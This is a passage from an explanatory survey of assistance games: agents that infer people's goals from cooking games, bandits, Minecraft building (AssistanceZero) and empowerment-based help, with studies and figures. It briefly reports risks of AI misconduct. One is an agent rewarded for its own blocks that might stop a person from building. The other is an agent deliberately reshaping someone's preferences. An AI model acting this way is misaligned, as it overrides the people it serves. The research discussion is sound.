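On a kitchen task with three ingredients, the standard method hadn't finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds. Larger versions of the task still required approximate methods, and most everyday tasks are even larger.

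The optimal strategies included signals that nobody had programmed. In one game, the person wants either a sandwich (two pieces of bread and one of meat) or a soup (one piece of bread, one of meat and two tomatoes). The agent starts with meat, since both recipes need it. Someone who wants soup prepares a tomato, because only the soup needs one. Someone who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Preparing bread would be more useful for making the sandwich, but soup also needs bread, so waiting is the clearer signal.

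A person who acts as if alone picks any ingredient their recipe needs. In simulations with three ingredients, pairs of such a person and an agent failed to make the right meal up to half the time, while pairs that used the optimal strategies always succeeded.

### When the lesson doesn't come

An agent that expects a person to teach it can read too much into ordinary behaviour. Hadfield-Menell describes a version of the cooking game in which people signal a soup with tomatoes and a sandwich with bread. When the agent sees bread, it infers that the person wants a sandwich, even though soup also needs bread, because it expects someone who wanted soup to start with tomatoes.

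Now suppose that half of people want a sandwich, half want soup, and all of them cook without thinking about the agent. Those who want a sandwich start with bread half the time, and those who want soup do so a third of the time. So of every five people who start with bread, three want a sandwich and two want soup. An agent that modeled people correctly would be 60% sure that a person who started with bread wanted a sandwich, while an agent that expected people to teach it would be certain.

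If both agents had to choose immediately, they would make the sandwich and be wrong equally often. But the first agent could calculate that a reliable answer was worth 0.4 of a meal, so it would ask as long as the question took up less than that. The second would see no reason to ask.

Malik and colleagues simulated different kinds of people in a game with four recipes. When the person taught the agent, the two made the right meal more than 90% of the time, even if the person sometimes made mistakes. When the person acted as if alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time if the person was rational and about 40% if not. These figures average over agents that modeled the person differently, so we can't tell from them how much harm came from misreading the person and how much from getting less information.

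An agent can also go wrong by not expecting the person to teach it. The agent in the paperclip example coped well, but an agent that expects people to cook on every turn couldn't interpret someone who waits as a way to signal that they want a sandwich. An agent could hedge by allowing for both kinds of person. If it thought that half of people signal with bread and tomatoes and half cook without thinking about signaling, seeing bread would make it 82% sure of the sandwich. Asking the person would then still be worth 0.18 of a meal.

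### Do people teach?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that experienced users would give demonstrations that help the agent learn quickly, even if that meant less immediate reward. Malik and colleagues looked for this in a pilot study they called very preliminary. Twelve people, ten of them with technical backgrounds, cooked with two virtual agents. One agent was designed to expect teaching and the other to expect ordinary behaviour, and the researchers told people which was the "student" and which was the "observer". Each player had only two turns, so nobody could finish a recipe alone. Each person played once with each agent at each of four difficulty levels, from two possible recipes to five.

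The agent that expected teaching did significantly better with five recipes, but there was no clear difference with fewer. Ten of the 12 people preferred this agent, and nine found it easier to work with. The five-recipe result comes from only 12 meals per agent, and the labels may have affected people's opinions.

Many people said they acted in much the same way with both agents, and one said she always picked ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. If people teach even when the agent doesn't expect it, an agent that ignores teaching wastes information. But these people knew the agent was trying to guess a recipe, and the game lasted only two turns. They might not keep up the effort for months with an assistant at home.

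Designers can also make teaching easier. In an experiment that Hadfield-Menell reports, 30 people specified rewards for an agent in five small grid worlds. In one condition, they wrote a single reward to work in all five. In the other, they wrote a separate reward for each world, and the agent inferred the preferences that best explained all five rewards. Working on one world at a time was faster and led to lower regret in 100 new worlds. People rated it 5.5 out of 7 on average for speed and ease of use, compared with 2.4 for the single reward. A second study, with 60 people and a simulated robot arm, gave similar results. So people may not need to plan clever lessons if the agent lets them deal with one situation at a time.

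### Learning what a signal means

Two players who want to cooperate can still fail if they haven't agreed on what a signal means. In Hadfield-Menell's example, a person demonstrates a task somewhere without lava, and the agent later has to decide whether to enter a place with lava. Half of people like lava and half dislike it equally strongly, and there are two equally good ways to demonstrate the task.

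If the person chooses between the two paths at random, the agent learns nothing about lava and is right half the time. Neither the person nor the agent can improve on this by changing strategy alone. If both use a code in which the first path means "go in" and the second means "stay out", the agent is always right. The reverse code works just as well, but if the person uses one code and the agent uses the other, the agent is always wrong.

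Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied whether a person and an agent can learn to coordinate through repeated play. In each round, the person sees a new θ, which might represent a mood or the task of the day, and takes an action. The agent sees the action but not θ, and responds. Both receive a reward between 0 and 1, which the agent sees. This is easier than when the reward is never observed, because the agent can learn by trial and error how to respond to each action.

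A joint policy consists of a rule for the person, which gives an action for each θ, and a rule for the agent, which gives a response to each action. *Assistance regret* compares the players' results with those of the best fixed joint policy in hindsight:

α × (total reward from the best joint policy) − (total reward received)

When α = 1, the players have to match the best policy to avoid regret. A smaller α sets a lower standard.

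With N values of θ, M actions for the person and K responses for the agent, there are M^N × K^M joint policies. For ten values of θ, five actions and ten responses, that is already nearly a trillion.

### Buttons on a remote control

To make the search manageable, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues turned it into a problem about the agent's policy alone. Think of the person's actions as buttons on a remote control. The agent's policy assigns one response to each button. The person then presses whichever button gives the best result for the current θ, so the value of a set S of button–response pairs is

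V(S) = the largest reward, given θ, from any pair in S

This function is *submodular*, which means that an extra option adds less value when the person already has more options. Suppose the best available button is worth 0.6. Adding one worth 0.9 gains 0.3, but would gain only 0.1 if the person already had a button worth 0.8.

Algorithms for submodular problems don't have to check every combination. This one first allows mixtures, which are easier to optimise, such as a button that is 30% one response and 70% another. It then chooses a single response for each button at random, in proportion to the mixture. This step can lose value. If each of ten buttons is 10% a good response, the mixture counts as one whole good response, but the random choice leaves the person without any good response about 35% of the time. With more buttons, this approaches 1/e, or about 37%. The algorithm can therefore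 guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e of the best policy's reward, or about 63%.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The proof starts from the problem of choosing a limited number of sets to cover as many items as possible, which is already known to be hard. In the corresponding game, each θ is an item and each of the agent's responses is a set. The limit on sets becomes the number of buttons the person has, and the reward is 1 if the agent's set contains the item.

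The guarantee is modest. If the best joint policy would earn 0.9 a round, the players could earn only 0.57 a round forever and still meet the guarantee, although they may do much better outside the worst case.

### A steady person and a flexible agent

The players also have to coordinate without a shared planner. In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' solution, the person runs the algorithm and follows their half of the joint policy, while the agent learns its half from the rewards. The agent tries different responses to each button separately and keeps those that work. If the person changed the meaning of the buttons every few rounds, the agent would never have time to learn the right responses.

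The researchers proved that, apart from a small allowance for bad luck, assistance regret is at most the regret of the person's algorithm plus what the agent loses by relearning its responses whenever that algorithm changes policy. A person who rarely changes policy is therefore a good match for an agent that adapts quickly. The researchers gave the person an algorithm that changes policy only about √T times in T rounds. The agent's loss grows as the square root of the product of T and the number of changes, so the total grows as √(T × √T), or T^(3/4). Both rates leave out logarithmic factors.

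The players can reduce the growth of regret to √T if they share a code from the start. Whenever the agent's policy changes, the person performs a prearranged random sequence of actions as an alert and then spells out the new policy. With four buttons, ten responses and a million rounds, communicating each change takes about 27 rounds. No method can beat the √T rate, except by logarithmic factors. To halve the average regret per round, the players need about four times as many rounds with the code and 16 times as many without it.

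The agent in the coded version doesn't use the rewards it sees, because the code specifies what it should do. It could therefore work without seeing them, but only because the person would do nearly all the learning and in effect program the agent.

Few people would run an optimisation algorithm in their heads or perform a 20-step alert. The theorems show that the two players can learn to cooperate, but not that ordinary people will do what this requires of them. The stability result is more practical because the T^(3/4) rate holds for any agent that adapts to changes as fast as theory allows, whatever method it uses. Such an assistant could benefit from people's consistent habits and still recover when those habits change.

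The guarantees also require that earlier play has no effect on θ. If it does, regret can grow in proportion to T. Suppose θ has three possible values, there are two buttons, and the agent earns a reward only by identifying θ. The best fixed policy succeeds in at least two-thirds of rounds, but an opponent who knew the players' strategies could limit them to half by always choosing the θ they were most likely to get wrong. People's preferences also change in response to what an assistant has done, though not adversarially.

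The person also has to know θ in every round and what each combination of actions would have been worth. Someone who has never tried most of the options is unlikely to know all this.

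## What if people are still finding out what they want?

A person can't teach an agent a preference they haven't discovered. Someone setting up a new desk may try several layouts before finding one that suits them, and an agent that treats every layout as a sign of their taste will learn the wrong preferences. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* models an agent that helps someone who is still learning through trial and error what they like.

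### The person suggests, the agent chooses

In each round, the person suggests an option based on what they have tried so far and how much they liked it. The agent sees the suggestion and chooses what the person gets, which may be a different option. Only the person knows how much they liked it, so the agent has to infer this from their later suggestions.

Helping is easy if the person already knows their preferences and only slips now and then. Suppose they suggest each option i with a fixed probability fᵢ, and suggest the best one most often. An agent that always chooses their most frequent suggestion so far has a total expected regret of at most

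Σ (μ* − μᵢ) / (√f* − √fᵢ)²

The sum is over the worse options, μᵢ is the average reward from option i, and the starred symbols refer to the best option. For the two meals and a person who names the right one 80% of the time, the bound is 1/(√0.8 − √0.2)² = 5, so on average the agent serves at most five wrong dinners, however many dinners it cooks. In an ordinary bandit, every method has some problems on which its regret grows at least logarithmically with time.

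The same copying rule can fail permanently when the person is still learning. Suppose their usual dish is always worth 0.6, while a new dish is worth 1 on 80% of evenings and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.8. The person suggests whatever has seemed best so far, starting with the new dish. One time in five, the first serving is bad and they go back to the usual dish. If the agent settles ties by following the latest suggestion, neither of them ever tries the new dish again. The person then loses an average of 0.2 an evening, and every further suggestion makes the agent more confident that the usual dish is better. A learner's mistake may not average out over time as a noisily rational person's would, because it can determine all the evidence that follows.

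The agent can avoid this by trying each option on scheduled evenings that become increasingly rare. It might serve the new dish on evenings 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and otherwise serve whatever the person has suggested most. This gives the dish only nine trials in the first thousand evenings, but the trials never stop, so the person eventually gets an accurate idea of every dish. The paper proves that the average regret then falls to zero, provided that the person suggests the dish with the best record more often than any other. A person can meet this condition even if they make random mistakes and explore far too little on their own, but not if they write off a dish after one bad dinner.

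### Explore, observe, exploit

In a variant of the problem, the agent decides each round whether to act or let the person act. It can see the person's choice only if it lets them act, so its behaviour shows when it is trying to learn from them.

When the researchers trained an agent to help a learner in this setting, it learned to act in three phases. It first tried the options evenly, so that the person could find out what each was like. It then let the person choose for a while and watched. For the remaining rounds, it took the option it had concluded was best. An agent trained to help someone who already knew their preferences skipped the first phase.

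The order matters because early choices contain little information about θ. If the agent watched first, it would mostly be watching guesses.

### A poor learner who is easy to help

A better learner isn't always easier to help. A person using the *win-stay, lose-shift* strategy repeats an option if it was good last time and otherwise switches to another at random. Suppose two meals are good on 80% and 40% of evenings. The person switches away from the better meal after 20% of servings and from the worse one after 60%, so they eat the worse one a quarter of the time. On average, they get one fewer good meal every ten evenings than if they always chose the better one, and they never improve.

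But this habit is very useful when an agent chooses the meals. The person suggests the meal they just had if it was good and a different one if it was bad, so the agent can work out every reward without seeing any of them. It can then run the best available bandit method on those rewards instead of following the suggestions. The paper proves that the pair can match the lowest regret possible in the ordinary bandit, where the learner sees the rewards directly.

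This works perfectly because each reward is either 1 or 0. If meals could be poor, decent or superb, the agent could no longer work out the reward from whether the person stayed or switched. The person's strategy doesn't have to be sensible. They could do just as well by always suggesting option 1 after a good result and option 0 after a bad one, provided that the agent knew this code.

The underlying limit is on how much the person's suggestions reveal. Suppose there are N options, each equally likely to be the best, and the agent picks a wrong one in round t with probability at most f(t). The information in the suggestions so far about which option is best must then satisfy

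information ≥ (1 − f(t)) log₂ N − 1 bits

With 16 options and a 5% chance of error, the bound is 0.95 × 4 − 1 = 2.8 bits. With two options, the bound is never positive, so it rules nothing out. When the bound is positive, the agent can't get around it with better inference. The person also can't reveal what they haven't experienced, so an agent that never lets them try enough options limits its own evidence.

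### Helping simulated learners

The researchers tested these ideas on simulated people who chose among four options for 50 rounds. Each option had its own hidden probability of giving a reward of 1, and otherwise gave 0. The researchers trained a neural network to assist each type of person, then averaged the results over 100,000 runs. Some of the simulated people were ε-greedy, and others used win-stay-lose-shift or Thompson sampling. Others used the *upper credible limit* strategy, a model of how people behave in bandit problems that is similar to an upper confidence bound rule but noisier. The rest used the *Gittins index*, an optimal strategy for a bandit that goes on forever with later rewards discounted.

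The table gives the change in total reward compared with leaving the person alone:

| Person's strategy | Agent with the correct model | Agent that assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Win-stay, lose-shift had a regret of 3.5 with the correct agent, close to the best unassisted strategy's 3.2. The changes in reward imply a regret of about 7.2 without help and 9.2 with the wrong model. The small loss for the Gittins index came from imperfect training, since an agent could have avoided it by copying the person.

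Assuming that the person already knew their preferences made the results worse for four of the five strategies. In a separate test, the researchers estimated the hidden rewards from five choices. Under the same wrong assumption, the estimates for three of the five strategies were worse than the starting guess, so the agent would have done better to ignore the choices.

An agent could often help people even when its model of how they learn was only roughly right. An agent trained to help an ε-greedy person also helped people using win-stay, lose-shift, Thompson sampling and the upper credible limit. An agent trained on the Gittins index harmed everyone except the upper-credible-limit learner. When we are unsure how a person learns, it therefore seems safer to assume a fairly simple learner than an ideal one. But the experiments used no data on how real people learn, and all five strategies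 are much tidier than most people's behaviour.

A person's bias can also be hard to separate from their preferences. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) simulated someone who judged options too cautiously. The agent could see which type of outcome occurred but not its value, and it tried to correct for the caution. When the riskier option was better, the average return rose from 82.0 to 84.1, compared with 100.4 for an unbiased learner, but the improvement was not statistically significant. When the safer option was better, the correction significantly reduced the return, from 161.4 to 159.2. The method also treats caution as an error, but a real person may dislike unpredictable results, and correcting for that dislike would remove part of θ.

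### What an observer can learn from a learner

Suppose the agent can only watch what the person tries, not choose it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked what such an observer could infer under two assumptions about the learner.

One approach assumes only that the person learns with *no regret*, meaning that their average regret falls to zero over time. The observer can then predict the person's best action by assuming it is whatever they did last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the person's total regret over T rounds stays below f(T), the observer's predictions lose at most 1 + f(T) in total. The extra 1 covers the first round, when the observer has to guess. The rule works because the observer repeats the person's mistakes one round later, and the person makes fewer and fewer of them.

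The observer can't learn the full reward this way. Someone who eats meal A every night may love A and dislike B, or may enjoy both equally, and their regret is zero in either case. Whatever the observer predicts, it will be wrong by a fixed amount every night in at least one of these cases. The error doesn't matter while A is available, but when the shop runs out, the observer can't tell whether the person would enjoy B.

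The proof relies on a learner who reveals as little as possible. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) showed that an observer can do better when it knows how the learner explores. Many bandit methods give up on a terrible option quickly and keep testing one that is nearly as good as the best, so the observer can tell how much worse an option is from when the learner gives up on it. But if the learner explores for a fixed period and then commits to one option, the observer learns only which option won.

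Even in the favourable case, good learners reveal the sizes of rewards slowly, because they try bad options less often and so give an observer less evidence of how bad those options are. Guo and colleagues proved that, if the learner tries an option n times on average, no observer can guarantee an average error below about 1/(16√n). Over T rounds, an efficient learner tries a worse option a number of times proportional to the logarithm of T. Halving the error takes four times as many tries, which means raising T to the fourth power, from a thousand rounds to a trillion.

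The other assumption Abdel Sadek and colleagues considered is that the learner is noisily rational. The person's estimate of each reward approaches the truth, and at every step they choose using the formula from the two-meal example, with a fixed β. The observer counts how often they choose each option and works backwards:

value of A − value of B = ln(share of A / share of B) / β

With β = ln 4, choosing A 80% of the time corresponds to a difference of 1, as before, and choosing it 60% of the time corresponds to a difference of 0.29. Early choices distort these shares, but their influence fades. If the person's total estimation error grows no faster than √T, the observer's total error grows no faster than √T times a logarithmic factor, so the observer's average error also falls to zero.

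| What the observer has to get right | Learner with no regret | Noisily rational learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Proved possible | Open |
| The probability of each choice | Proved impossible | Open |
| The value of every action | Proved possible only for the other learner; impossible here | Proved possible |

The entries are the same whether the person faces one repeated choice or moves between situations. If the person moves between situations, the guarantee in the bottom-right entry gives less weight to those they rarely visit.

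An observer that knows every value almost exactly must also be nearly right about the best action. So for a single repeated choice, the proved result implies that the average errors in the upper two rows shrink. The open entries refer to a tighter guarantee that Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture. Unlike their proved bound, it would not become very weak when the person hardly ever picks some option.

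The noisily rational learner reveals more partly because they never stop making mistakes. With a fixed β, the person who chooses A 80% of the time will still eat the wrong dinner one night in five after years of experience. The observer also has to know β. If the person became more consistent as they learned, the observer could mistake their growing confidence for a stronger preference.

*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) has a more modest goal, which is to infer how much better the learner currently believes one option is than another, whether or not that belief is true. This is possible while the learner is still exploring but becomes unreliable once the learner nearly always chooses the same option. The meal formula has the same problem. Raising A's share from 60% to 61% raises the inferred difference in value by 0.03, while raising it from 99% to 99.9%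 adds 1.67, so when the share is close to 100%, a small counting error causes a large error in the estimate.

The observer also needs many choices made with the same beliefs. In one of their simulations, the learner updated its beliefs only after every 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices. A person learns something from almost every dinner, so the observer would have only a few choices to work from before the person's beliefs changed again.

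### Tastes that people never discover

People can settle into a stable routine without finding what they like best. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, studied this in an online experiment with 646 people, who spent a budget on imaginary fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, but participants saw only a rough guess of that value until they tried the fruit. They could always buy bread, worth 65 points.

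Most people learned the values of most fruits, then slowed down and left some untried. Their beliefs about the untried fruits became too pessimistic over time. People who guessed too high bought the fruit and learned its value, but someone who guessed 55 for a fruit worth 75 thought it was worse than bread and had no reason to buy it. The resulting losses fell in later rounds but didn't disappear.

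The researchers assigned the values themselves, so the experiment is evidence about when people try things, not about whether real tastes are fixed and waiting to be found. But it weakens an agent's common inference that someone who makes the same choice for years knows what they want, because that person may only have stopped trying alternatives. In *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (2025), Delaney and colleagues reach the same conclusion through theory, and find that people are less likely to discover a taste for things that are expensive or that they must buy in large quantities.

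This suggests an agent can help by arranging a small portion or a one-day trial of something the person has probably misjudged, especially if they would benefit for a long time. If they have already tried it several times, another trial is mostly a nuisance.

In February 2014, a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of two days, and many commuters had to find another way to work. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card records to compare their routes before and after. In *The upside of London Tube strikes* (2015), they report that around one in 20 stuck with their new route. The effect was stronger where the Tube map distorts distances more, which supports the idea that people had been missing information. According to Larcom, quoted by the University of Cambridge, the lasting benefit to these few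 outweighed the inconvenience to everyone else.

The finding is a good reason for an agent to offer unfamiliar options more often than people's past choices would justify, but a weak reason to impose them by blocking their usual routes. About 19 in 20 commuters put up with the disruption and went back to what they had done before. An agent with a map could have suggested alternatives only to the people likely to gain from them, and those people could have refused.

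Sometimes an agent can show the person an option without committing them to it. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to help people who had only a vague idea of what they wanted to write. Someone who wants "a unique tone" may be unable to say what kind, but may recognise the right one, or rule out a wrong one, when they see a draft. The training used simulated users who could request a detail only after the model had asked about it or shown them something relevant.

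In a study with 75 people, 84% of those using the trained model rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for one that was only instructed to help people explore. With about 25 people in each group, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. The study therefore provides little evidence of a large benefit, but showing drafts is still sensible when people can't answer a question.

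### A later preference is not always a corrected mistake

Kim and colleagues distinguish discovering a preference from constructing one. Their simulated users could discover only preferences they were already disposed to have, and they kept each one they discovered. A real person may start with no leaning and form a preference from whatever the assistant happens to show them. The researchers found a genuine reversal of preference in only four of the 75 conversations, but writing sessions of about 15 minutes are a poor test of how tastes change over months.

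Chapman and Gneezy (2024) separate preference discovery from acquired taste and habit. Suppose a tea drinker is served coffee for a month and then asks for it. They may have discovered on the first morning that they liked it. They may have disliked it at first and acquired the taste by drinking it. Or they may ask for it out of habit, without liking it any more than before. An agent that sees only their requests can't tell these cases apart, and one that assumes θ never changes will treat them all as discovery.

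People also switch because they are bored. In *Learning by consuming in the lab*, Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues (2026) had people choose repeatedly between musical styles and recorded how satisfied they were after each choice. Their model of how people learn their tastes had to allow for *satiation*, the loss of enjoyment that comes with repetition. Someone who switches styles may like the old one as much as ever and return to it after a break.

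Whether the agent did well depends on why the person switched. Suppose the person initially values tea at 0.7 a morning and coffee at 0.3, and the agent serves coffee for 30 mornings, after which they value coffee at 0.8. If coffee was worth 0.8 to them all along and they had misjudged it, the agent gained them 0.1 a morning from the start. If the taste took all 30 mornings to develop, and coffee was worth only 0.3 until then, they lost 0.4 a morning, or 12 in total, and would need another 120 mornings of coffee to make it up. They would ask for coffee at the end in both cases, so their final choice doesn't show which happened.

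Asking how the person liked the first few cups of coffee would help the agent tell whether they are discovering a taste they already had, which should show up early, or acquiring a new one, which should grow. Offering tea again later would also help, in case the person has only fallen into a habit. But if the agent is planning a month of coffee in the hope that the person will come to like it, it should ask before the first cup. People have preferences about whether to acquire a new taste, and an agent that deliberately changes what someone wants is no longer just helping them find out what they want.

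## Can goal-inferring assistants work on large tasks with real people?

Researchers have solved assistance games mainly for very small problems, such as Malik and colleagues' cooking games. Seven years after *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, its first author judged that such formal models had been too hard to apply to large systems and complicated settings, and had not been very fruitful as theory either. Hardly anyone in AI safety had built on the paper. By 2022 developers had settled on RLHF, a cruder method in which nobody acts alongside the agent and the agent doesn't allow for people's uncertainty about their own preferences.

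If a person knows θ, the agent only needs a belief about θ, but if they are still learning it, the agent needs a belief about their belief. That is much harder to track, and the POMDP solvers of the time scaled badly. That paper worked around this for bandits with four options by training a neural network in simulation, but it wasn't obvious that anything similar would work on a much larger task.

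### A house the agent can't see

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets up an assistance game in Minecraft, a block-building video game. The person wants to build a particular house and sees it as a transparent blueprint. The agent sees the blocks and the person's actions, but not the blueprint. Both players can move, place a block or break one. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten kinds of block, counting air. This gives over 20,000 possible actions, though most are impossible at any given moment. θ is the finished house. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals.

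Placing or breaking a block gets a reward of 1 if it brings the building a step closer to the blueprint, and −1 if it moves the building a step further away. Some kinds of help, such as digging out a foundation once the person has marked its outline, require little knowledge of θ, but adding the final decorations requires much more.

The agent trains with a simulated person, whose blueprint comes from a collection of houses that real players built. The researchers know the blueprint, so they can score every block. The agent can't see a score when it later helps a real person with a new house, so it does its trial and error with simulated people during training.

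### Why trial and error taught the agent to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method in which the agent plays many games and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. The agent easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint, but it was no help when it couldn't. The simulated person took 200 actions when building alone and 203 with the agent, which built none of the house.

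If a block has probability p of being right, placing it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. An untrained agent places blocks almost at random, so p is well below one half and building loses reward, while doing nothing earns 0. The agent therefore stops building before it has learned to guess well, and then rarely finds out what good guesses earn. The shared reward also depends on the person's actions, which makes it harder to tell whether the agent helped.

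The researchers tried several remedies, including an extra incentive to place correct blocks. The best version built 7% of the house and reduced the person's actions to 191. It relied partly on rewarding the agent only for its own blocks, which Laidlaw and colleagues warn could be dangerous. An agent with that reward might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

### Predicting the house, then planning

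Their AssistanceZero algorithm extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. AlphaZero chooses moves by *tree search*, which means simulating many sequences of moves and concentrating on the promising ones. For this it has to know what each move leads to and what it is worth. In an assistance game, both depend on θ, so AssistanceZero has to predict them. From the history of the game, its neural network estimates:

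- which of its own actions look promising;
- how much reward is still to come;
- which kind of block belongs at each location;
- what the person will do next.

To look a step ahead, the agent picks an action for itself, draws a likely action for the person from its predictions, and works out what the building would then look like. It estimates the reward by averaging over possible houses:

estimated reward = Σ P(θ | history) × R(state, both actions, θ)

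If the agent is 90% sure that an empty location should hold stone, placing stone there is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If it is only 40% sure, the same action is worth −0.2, so the agent does better to wait and watch.

The agent keeps a probability for each of ten block types at each of 1,100 locations, or 11,000 numbers in all, so it never has to list the 10^400 possible houses. These probabilities are enough to estimate the reward because the reward adds up block by block. They would work less well if the value of one block depended on the others, as when a staircase is useful only if it reaches the next floor.

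The agent can also learn to predict houses while standing still, because the researchers know the blueprint in every training game and can train the network's predictions against it. PPO, by contrast, had to learn both to predict and to act from the same noisy reward.

With the same simulated person as before, the new agent built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158. Together they finished 80% of the house, compared with 71% for the person alone. Switching off the tree search after training made no difference, so the network had already learned what it could from the search. In a separate test, an agent with no memory of earlier moves gave no measurable help, as we would expect if helping depends on inferring θ from what the person has done.

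### Choosing whom to practise on

An agent that trains with a simulated person may learn habits that work only with that simulation. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two learned to maximise reward. One of these used PPO with some randomness, which approximates a noisily rational person, and the other used AlphaZero. Three imitated recordings of five people playing 18 games, half alone and half with help from an experienced player. The last three combined imitation with tree search, so they planned ahead but favoured moves that people tend to make.

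The table shows four of the models. Prediction error is cross-entropy, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the actions people took.

| Human model | Prediction error | House built after 3 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only (PPO) | 12.2 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward only (AlphaZero) | 6.9 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.9 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
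| Imitation with search | 2.0 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-only models build much too quickly and predict people badly. Pure imitation is best at predicting people's individual moves, but its small errors accumulate and it falls behind. The combined model comes close on both measures, although one of its settings was chosen partly to match people's speed.

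They then tested agents trained with each model on all the others. Agents trained with the reward-only models did worst, and those trained with the combined models did best overall. The noisily rational formula may describe a choice between two meals well enough but still be a poor model of someone making hundreds of small moves.

With the combined model, the agent reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179, a saving of about 65, and built 26% of the house. The saving is larger partly because this simulated person finishes more of the house than the earlier one did, which makes the job longer.

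Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, found that the choice of simulated user also matters for chatbots. They trained copies of one language model with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. In a study of 283 people doing writing tasks, a copy trained with a language model told to play a user did no better than the untrained original, winning 51% of comparisons. A copy trained with a model fitted to real users' messages won 58%. In a separate benchmark test, using a more capable model to play the user brought no significant gain. The more capable model probably wrote more fluently without behaving any more like a real user.

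### Sixteen people and four kinds of help

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their AssistanceZero agent with 16 people. Each person built the same house five times, the first time for practice. They did the other four builds in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an agent trained to imitate an expert helper, and with a human expert. The participants weren't told how the helpers differed.

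Participants rated the AssistanceZero agent's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained agent and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

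With only 16 people, the averages are rough, but the gap between the two agents is well outside the margins of error. It is less clear whether the imitation-trained agent was a strong baseline, because although the researchers tried 540 combinations of settings for it, it had only nine recorded games of expert help to imitate. They didn't test full RLHF, partly because evaluators would struggle to say whether, for example, a step to the left was more helpful than a step up.

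The study is good evidence against the claim that assistance games are too hard to solve at scale. But the method relies on a large collection of realistic goals and a way to score any result against any goal. Minecraft offers both, while nobody has a similar collection of what people want from a holiday or from medical treatment. The participants could also see their goal, θ, on the screen, so the method hasn't been tested on people who are still finding out what they want.

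*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* extends assistance games to goals that people express in words, which earlier solvers couldn't handle. Its agent keeps a short list of written guesses about what the user wants and has a language model rate how well each fits the conversation. The agent satisfied 56–59% of preferences on simulated household tasks, compared with 44% for an agent trained to ask clarifying questions. Language models played all the users, so the results of Suh and colleagues are a reason for caution.

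*Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) adds another unknown to the agent's model of the person, which is what that person is able to evaluate. The agent should infer this too, because how someone responds to a proposal depends on whether they can judge it. For example, if a person accepts a floor plan they can't read, the agent learns little about the house they want.

### Helping without guessing the goal

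A rival approach does without θ. The agent tries to increase the person's *empowerment*, a measure of how much their actions can affect what happens. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use this definition:

empowerment = max I(actions; later state)

I is mutual information, which here measures how much we can learn from the person's actions about the state they end up in. The maximum is over the ways they might choose those actions. If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. In the two-meal example, an agent that cooks A and throws B away leaves one possible dinner, or 0 bits. An agent that keeps both in the fridge leaves two, or 1 bit. It needs no belief about which meal the person prefers, but the person then has to do the cooking.

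Du and colleagues compared this with goal inference in a grid where blocks trap a simulated person. The agent can move the blocks but doesn't know where the person wants to go. These are the results when the person starts in the centre:

| Agent | Person reaches the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
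| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference works best when the list of goals is short and correct. When it fails, the agent has often put a block on the square the person wants. The person then waits beside it, which gives the agent no new evidence, so neither makes progress. An empowerment agent would move the block because the block limits where the person can go.

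The researchers also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A "copilot" that couldn't see the flags adjusted the player's controls. People landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot had been trained with a small bonus for empowerment, and 17% of the time when it hadn't. The bonus led the copilot to steady the craft, which made it easier to steer. Both versions of the copilot were also rewarded for landing in the right place, so the experiment shows that empowerment is a useful addition to a known reward, but not that it can replace one.

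Calculating empowerment becomes impractical in larger settings because the agent has to consider everything the person could do. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) instead uses *effective empowerment*, which measures how much the person's actual actions influence later states. The agent learns to predict later states both with and without knowing the person's current action. The more the action improves the prediction, the more influence the person has.

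The paper proves a link to the person's reward:

average reward ≥ (e/β) × √(effective empowerment)

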